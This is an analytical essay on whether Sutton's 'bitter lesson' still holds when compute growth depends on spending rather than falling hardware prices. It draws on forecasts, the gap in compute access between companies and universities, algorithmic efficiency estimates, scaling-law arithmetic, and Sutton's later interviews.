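In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated from OpenAI's reported spending projections that the company's compute would grow at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slow. They forecast that this slowdown would delay AI agents from reaching a one-month "time horizon" until 2033, instead of 2029. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. It had doubled every seven months since 2019.

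In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew 1.37x a year instead of 4.17x, its logarithmic growth rate would fall to 22% of its former value, and the time horizon would double every 32 months instead of every 7. The model assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as developers can run larger experiments. The test of the model was also small. It fitted one line to two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the gains from compute seemed to level off somewhat at the high end.

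*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* makes nearly the opposite assumption, that yearly gains of about 3x from algorithms and 1.4x from hardware will continue even if AI investment stays at a constant share of GDP. Together, these gains would be equivalent to ten times as much compute every 1.6 years. Today's pace is faster, because training compute is growing 4.17x a year, which combined with the same 3x from algorithms gives a tenfold increase in about 11 months. The two forecasts differ mainly on whether better algorithms depend on a growing supply of compute.

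The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for different reasons. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He argues that reinforcement learning improves only a limited set of skills, mostly those where a computer can check the result, and that letting models reason for longer steeply raises their costs. His forecast is about progress in AI, not the supply of chips, so full order books at Nvidia would not refute it.

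Most of these forecasts cover years still to come, but Asterisk's, from 2023, has already failed. It calculated that if slow memory was the limiting factor, training compute could grow at most threefold by 2030, a world that "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The name is weak evidence of the model's size, but Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020. The calculation treated memory speed as a fixed limit on a whole training run, although each additional chip brings its own memory.

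Epoch AI's 2024 ranking of constraints for 2030 put power first. The ranking has not held up well so far, since Epoch's later data show that packaging and then memory held back chip production in 2025. Power may still become the tighter limit by 2030.

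## What the thesis claims when growth has to be paid for

Whichever limit arrives first, most of the growth in compute now happens because someone pays for it. Sutton's essay makes three claims that depend on hardware to different degrees:

1. General methods make better use of added compute than knowledge-based methods do.
2. Researchers should plan for much more compute than they have today.
3. General methods must win in the long run.

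While computing got cheaper every year, there was little reason to separate them.

The price of compute does not affect which method gains more from it. If ten times more compute helps a general method more than its rival, that is true whether the extra compute costs nothing or a billion dollars. Someone can accept this claim and still decide that the compute is not worth buying.

Whether it makes sense to plan for more compute depends on who is planning. If the price of computing stopped falling, a researcher on a fixed budget would be right to assume constant computation, and by Sutton's reasoning she should build human knowledge into her methods. She could still design a method for a company to scale up later, but she would have trouble testing whether it scales.

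The claim that general methods must win depends on compute growing until they overtake their rivals. If the price of compute stays constant, the budget has to grow by the same factor as the compute. At the rate found for chess, a general method 300 Elo points behind needs 17 times as much compute, so a $1 million project becomes a $17 million one. A method 1,000 points behind needs nearly 14,000 times as much, which raises the budget to about $14 billion. If prices don't fall, general methods win only where someone considers the result worth the cost of closing the gap.

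### Six years with one source of growth removed

From 2019 to 2025, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year, or 244-fold in total, while their hardware cost grew 1.9x a year, or 47-fold in total. The table shows what would have happened with only one of the two sources of growth. The Elo column uses the chess rate of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Source of growth from March 2019 | Growth by March 2025 | Equivalent gain in chess | Date of a 244-fold increase |
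|---|---|---|---|
| Higher spending and cheaper hardware | 244x | 578 points | March 2025 |
| Higher spending only | 47x | 405 points | Late 2027 |
| Cheaper hardware only | 5.2x | 173 points | Early 2039 |

If price-performance had stopped improving when Sutton published his essay, the leading machines would still have doubled in performance every 13 months. A company with a growing budget would have reached the 2025 level of performance less than three years late. But at 2019 prices, the hardware for Colossus would have cost about $36 billion instead of $7 billion.

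A researcher with a constant budget would have lost her whole fivefold gain and had exactly as much compute in 2025 as in 2019.

The 47-fold figure is likely too high for a world without hardware progress, because some companies would probably have spent less if each dollar had bought less.

### Compute for those who wait and for those who pay

Growth through spending helps only people with access to the money, whereas a fall in prices also helps a student with an old grant and an unfashionable method. Over the same six years, companies' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% to 80%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7x a year and that of the leading public ones 1.9x, so the companies' lead widened about eightfold. The United States hosts 75% of this capacity, while Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom,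 all important in traditional supercomputing, now have marginal shares.

University researchers usually work on a far smaller scale. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. In the same year, companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and Epoch AI identified none from a university. Access is unequal among universities too. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities were about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

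If the four GPUs were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, the largest known training run would take them almost 10,000 years. At their rated speeds, they could do the arithmetic for the 2012 network AlexNet in about six minutes. Cheaper and faster chips have put past breakthroughs within reach of a small group, roughly as Sutton promised, but they have not kept that group near the frontier.

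The difference looks smaller in published research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examines papers from leading conferences on language processing. Papers with at least one industry participant reported 84.8% more GPU capacity than others, after adjusting for year, topic and venue. Collaborations between companies and universities reported 56.8% more, but their advantage disappeared once the regression also accounted for industry participation, so it seems to come from having a company involved. Companies do not publish most of their largest experiments, which probably explains why the gap is many thousandfold in machines but less than twofold in papers.

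Whether less compute makes academic work less influential is disputed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that institutions with more computing power tend to produce more cited papers, though the link with the number of GPUs alone is modest. These correlations don't show that computing power causes the citations, because rich institutions also attract well-known researchers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* adds that academics have often responded to scarcity with ideas that others later scaled up. This is compatible with Sutton's advice, as long as small experiments can identify the methods that will work at large scale.

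### Growth that depends on expected returns

For decades, buyers of office computers, game consoles and phones paid for better chips, so computing became cheaper for AI researchers whether or not anyone believed Sutton's lesson. Now AI companies pay for much of the growth because they expect more compute to produce better models and better models to earn more money. That expectation is close to Sutton's thesis. If investors gave it up, compute would grow much more slowly, and the thesis would lose much of its support.

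Expectations played a part in Moore's law too. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) describes it as a coordination device. Chipmakers invested on the assumption that the doublings would continue, and their investment helped to produce them. But demand for chips came from thousands of uses, most of them unrelated to AI, so disappointment with neural networks in 1995 would hardly have slowed the fall in prices. Today it could sharply reduce spending on accelerators.

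The thesis can still be tested despite this circle, because belief alone cannot make a model better. Companies find out with each new generation whether the extra compute helped. But a method that nobody funds is never tested this way. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* argues that a method's scalability becomes visible only once investment has eased the limits on computing. The article compares AI with the Manhattan Project, which people doubted because of its cost, not because they thought it was physically impossible. It suggests that many people underestimated AI because they did not foresee how much money would go into it.

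In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Neil Thompson and colleagues warned that if sources of improvement such as Moore's law ran out, exponential increases in computing would bring exponential increases in cost. They expected improvements at that cost to be "economically unappetizing" and progress in many areas to slow.

Each tenfold increase in compute brings roughly the same improvement, so at constant prices each improvement costs ten times as much as the one before. Suppose an organization spends S a year on computing and values the next improvement at V a year. Multiplying its computing by ten costs an extra 9S a year, so it should stop once 9S exceeds V. Falling prices postpone that point by reducing S. If prices don't fall, the organization continues only if V is very large or keeps growing.

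In one of their own cases, the oil company BP, ten times more computing went with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of exploratory wells that succeeded. But as the easy wells ran out, the success rate at any given level of computing fell by 14 points a year. To keep its success rate constant, BP would have had to multiply its computing by about 2.1 every year. That would mean raising spending by 50% a year if price-performance doubled every two years, and by 110% a year if prices didn't fall. A dry onshore well costs $5 million to $8 million, so the computing may be worth buying for a while, but no company can double its computing budget every year for long.

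Buyers have so far been very willing to pay for improvements in the largest AI models. Capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Anthropic's spending on compute quadrupled in a year. This does not refute the prediction, which applies only once computation stops getting cheaper, because computation kept getting cheaper until the end of 2025. The year 2026 comes closer to a test, since spending kept rising even as compute rents rose, but demand for compute partly caused the shortage that raised those rents.

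The prediction also covered many areas, and AI is the exception because its investors expect enormous returns. Budgets for traditional supercomputers, by contrast, grew slowly. Even in AI, spending is evidence only of what buyers expect to earn, and Anthropic still made a loss in the third quarter of 2026.

### Better algorithms as a third source of growth

Developers can also get more from the compute they already have by using new methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Estimates of how fast this algorithmic efficiency improves differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

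| Estimate | What became cheaper | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012 to 2019 | Compute needed to match AlexNet in image recognition | 1.7x |
| *GATE* | Compute needed for AI tasks in general | About 2x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2024 to 2025 | Price of a given test score, after removing cheaper hardware | About 3x |
| AI Index, late 2022 to late 2024 | Price of answers at the level of GPT-3.5 | More than 16x |

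The general estimate of 2x comes from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that draws on several studies of different tasks. Lu takes the AI Index figure from Stanford University's annual report on AI. Cheaper hardware, smaller profit margins and competition contributed to that drop in price, along with better algorithms.

If algorithmic efficiency had doubled every year, it would have grown 64-fold over the six years of the thought experiment, more than the 47-fold rise in spending. Together with cheaper hardware, this would have given a researcher on a constant budget the equivalent of about 330 times her original compute. Hernandez and Brown call this combined quantity effective compute. The leading laboratories also benefit from better algorithms, so the researcher does not catch up with them, but she gains much more than the fivefold increase from hardware alone.

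Hernandez and Brown found algorithmic gains about as large as those that Moore's law brought to hardware, and suggested there might be an "algorithmic Moore's Law", though only in areas of AI with high investment. If better algorithms require many researchers and large experiments, a fall in spending on AI would slow this source of growth too.

Some software improvements make a computation faster without changing the number of operations. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) used different programs to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on the same 18-core computer.

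| Program | Speed-up over the first version |
|---|---|
| Python | 1 |
| Java | 11 |
| C | 47 |
| C, using all the cores | 366 |
| Reorganized to make better use of fast memory | 6,727 |
| With instructions that process several numbers at once | 23,224 |
| With such instructions chosen by hand | 62,806 |

The running time fell from about seven hours to 0.41 seconds. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would take almost 32 years to deliver the same speedup. But a programmer can get this speedup only once, because the final program already ran at about 40% of the computer's peak speed. AI developers have also had most of the speedup for years, because the software they use to build neural networks calls highly tuned code for multiplying matrices. Leiserson and colleagues themselves expected gains from software to be uneven and sporadic, unlike the steady improvement that smaller transistors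 brought to every program.

Lu nevertheless argues that continued progress requires efficiency to keep doubling. He starts from the finding that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls as a power of compute:

L = E + K × C^(−κ)

where C is compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, and K and κ are constants. The excess loss is the part above the floor. Lu then holds the physical resources used each year constant and lets efficiency double β times a year. Efficiency here includes chips, number formats, network designs and software. If C counts all the computation accumulated since the start, the excess loss after t years, as a share of its original value, is

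X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2))^(−κ)

With Lu's value of κ = 0.063, halving the excess loss takes about 60,000 times as much compute. The formula gives these results:

| Doublings of efficiency | Fall in excess loss after 10 years | Time to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 60,000 years |
| One every two years | 25% | 29 years |
| One every 16 months | 31% | 20 years |

Without any doublings, compute accumulates only in proportion to time, and progress almost stops. Even then, the formula overstates progress, because developers often train a new model from scratch. In that case, last year's computation does not add to this year's, and a constant supply would bring no progress at all.

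The word "requires" in Lu's title is mathematically too strong, because a budget that doubles every two years has almost the same effect on compute as efficiency that doubles every two years. His argument is convincing only if we also assume that budgets cannot keep doubling for decades. In the formula, the efficiency doublings can come from better chips or better software, so a stall in hardware alone would not end progress.

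### Do better algorithms vindicate Sutton or Brooks?

Brooks can claim algorithmic progress as support because people had to invent the better methods. He wrote in 2019 that most learning systems needed a person to design a suitable network and training procedure, and that Sutton's followers had only moved human ingenuity elsewhere. His favourite example was the convolutional network, whose designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in an image. He thought a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

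Sutton can reply that he opposed building in what people think they know about chess, speech or vision, not ingenuity in general. A better training procedure contains no such knowledge. Sutton and colleagues wanted researchers to rely less on "human insight into the problem domain" and human-labelled training data, and to work instead on methods that scale. Their own research plan lists algorithms that people still have to invent.

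The disagreement between Sutton and Brooks depends on what counts as knowledge. One useful test is whether an improvement carries over to unrelated tasks. Faster matrix multiplication helps almost every neural network, which supports Sutton's view. Brooks wanted a special stage for recognizing colours under different lighting, and because that would help only with vision, it supports his. Convolution falls in between, since it assumes something about images but also works for sound. In his essay, Sutton accepts convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" as part of modern vision systems, which concedes some of Brooks's point.

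An Econlib article takes a middle position, arguing that human insight has shifted from encoding intelligence directly to shaping and steering systems that learn, so labour and capital remain complements. A reader, Brent Buckner, objected in a comment that calling for better learning algorithms does not refute the bitter lesson. He also expected people to contribute less to those algorithms as AI companies automate their research.

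Most of the gains in the table of estimates came from better general methods, which supports Sutton's view of what to build. Brooks was right, though, that researchers should count human work as well as computation when they add up the resources a method needs. Sutton also wrote that with constant computation, human knowledge of the task would be one of the only ways to make progress. The gains show that better general algorithms are another major way, which matters if hardware stalls.

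### Hooker and the meek models

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Sara Hooker goes further and doubts that more compute still reliably improves performance. She argues that the relationship between the two is uncertain and changing quickly, and that faith in scale has marginalized universities and discouraged companies from publishing. Small models now often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon with 180 billion.

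That comparison overstates the saving in compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. So although Llama 3 had 22 times fewer parameters, it used only about 5 times less compute. The example still supports Hooker, because a fivefold saving in less than a year is substantial. But developers can apply the same improvements to a large model, and Mertens and colleagues found that, for the best models, training compute still accounted for most of the differences in performance. Hooker's evidence is strongest against the idea that only the largest models are useful.

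Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, accept that more compute lowers a model's loss but argue that the advantage of having more will eventually shrink. As all models approach the same minimum loss, even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's has little left to gain. Models trained on modest budgets, the "meek" models of the title, then come close to the best.

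Lu's version of the scaling law allows a rough check. Suppose two developers start with equal compute. The leader's grows 4.17x a year, and the other, on a constant budget, gets 1.37x a year from cheaper hardware. As a share of the original excess loss, the gap between them after t years is

1.37^(−κt) − 4.17^(−κt)

The gap widens and then closes. It peaks after about 22 years if κ = 0.063, and after about 9 years if κ is about 0.15, the value implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 study of language models. In both cases, it peaks at half of the original excess loss.

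After nine years the leader would be spending roughly 20,000 times as much as its rival, so a training run that began at $500 million would cost around $10 trillion. The leader could not afford that, so its budget would stop growing well before diminishing returns closed the gap. From then on, cheaper hardware would help both developers equally, and with the larger value of κ the gap would shrink by about 5% a year. The developer with less money may still catch up, but in this calculation it does so slowly, and mainly because the leader can't keep increasing its spending.

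There are other reasons for doubt. A small improvement in predicting text may decide whether a model can finish a long task, so loss is an imperfect measure of usefulness. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning serve goals other than predicting a fixed body of text, so the same floor may not apply to them. A rich company can also run a million copies of a model while a poorer company can run only one.

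If Gundlach and colleagues are right, however, leading developers have less reason to keep raising their budgets, because their customers could soon get nearly the same quality elsewhere. Diminishing returns would then undermine the spending that drives most of the growth in compute. General methods would still have won, but ordinary researchers would have to wait for cheaper hardware to benefit from them, much as Sutton described.

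### What Sutton has said since 2019

Sutton has continued to rely on falling computing costs. In 2022, according to Amii, he estimated about a one-in-four chance of an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030, and expected the odds to rise every year after that because computing power was becoming cheaper.

Sutton has been much less enthusiastic about the language models that absorbed most of the new spending. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. On this view, the investment boom is an awkward test of his thesis, because much of the money has gone to a method he regards as only partly general.

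Sutton returned to Moore's law in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode that My Podcast Data's *Training Data* (2026) dates to 18 August 2026. He summed up the bitter lesson without mentioning hardware, saying that researchers should not let human knowledge distract them and should look for "fancy algorithms that will scale with computation". But he appealed to Moore's law to defend the goal of Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed. They want to run a continually learning model with a trillion parameters on 20 watts. Javed admitted that this is impossible today, because memory alone would probably use more power than that.

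Sutton answered that "five to ten years is two orders of magnitude of Moore's Law", assuming a doubling every 18 months. At that rate, a system that needs 2,000 watts now would need only 20 in ten years. When one of the hosts asked why laboratories use so much more power than necessary, he joked that it was how they "show they're real men". His forecast depended on efficiency improving rather than on budgets growing.

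His arithmetic is right for ten years, but five years would bring only a tenfold gain. He used the same rate in his old slides, and it is faster than any rate measured recently. The performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers has grown by 34% a year, and at that rate a hundredfold improvement would take about 16 years. Better algorithms could shorten the wait, as Javed expects, but with hardware improvements alone the 2,000-watt system would reach 20 watts in about 2042.
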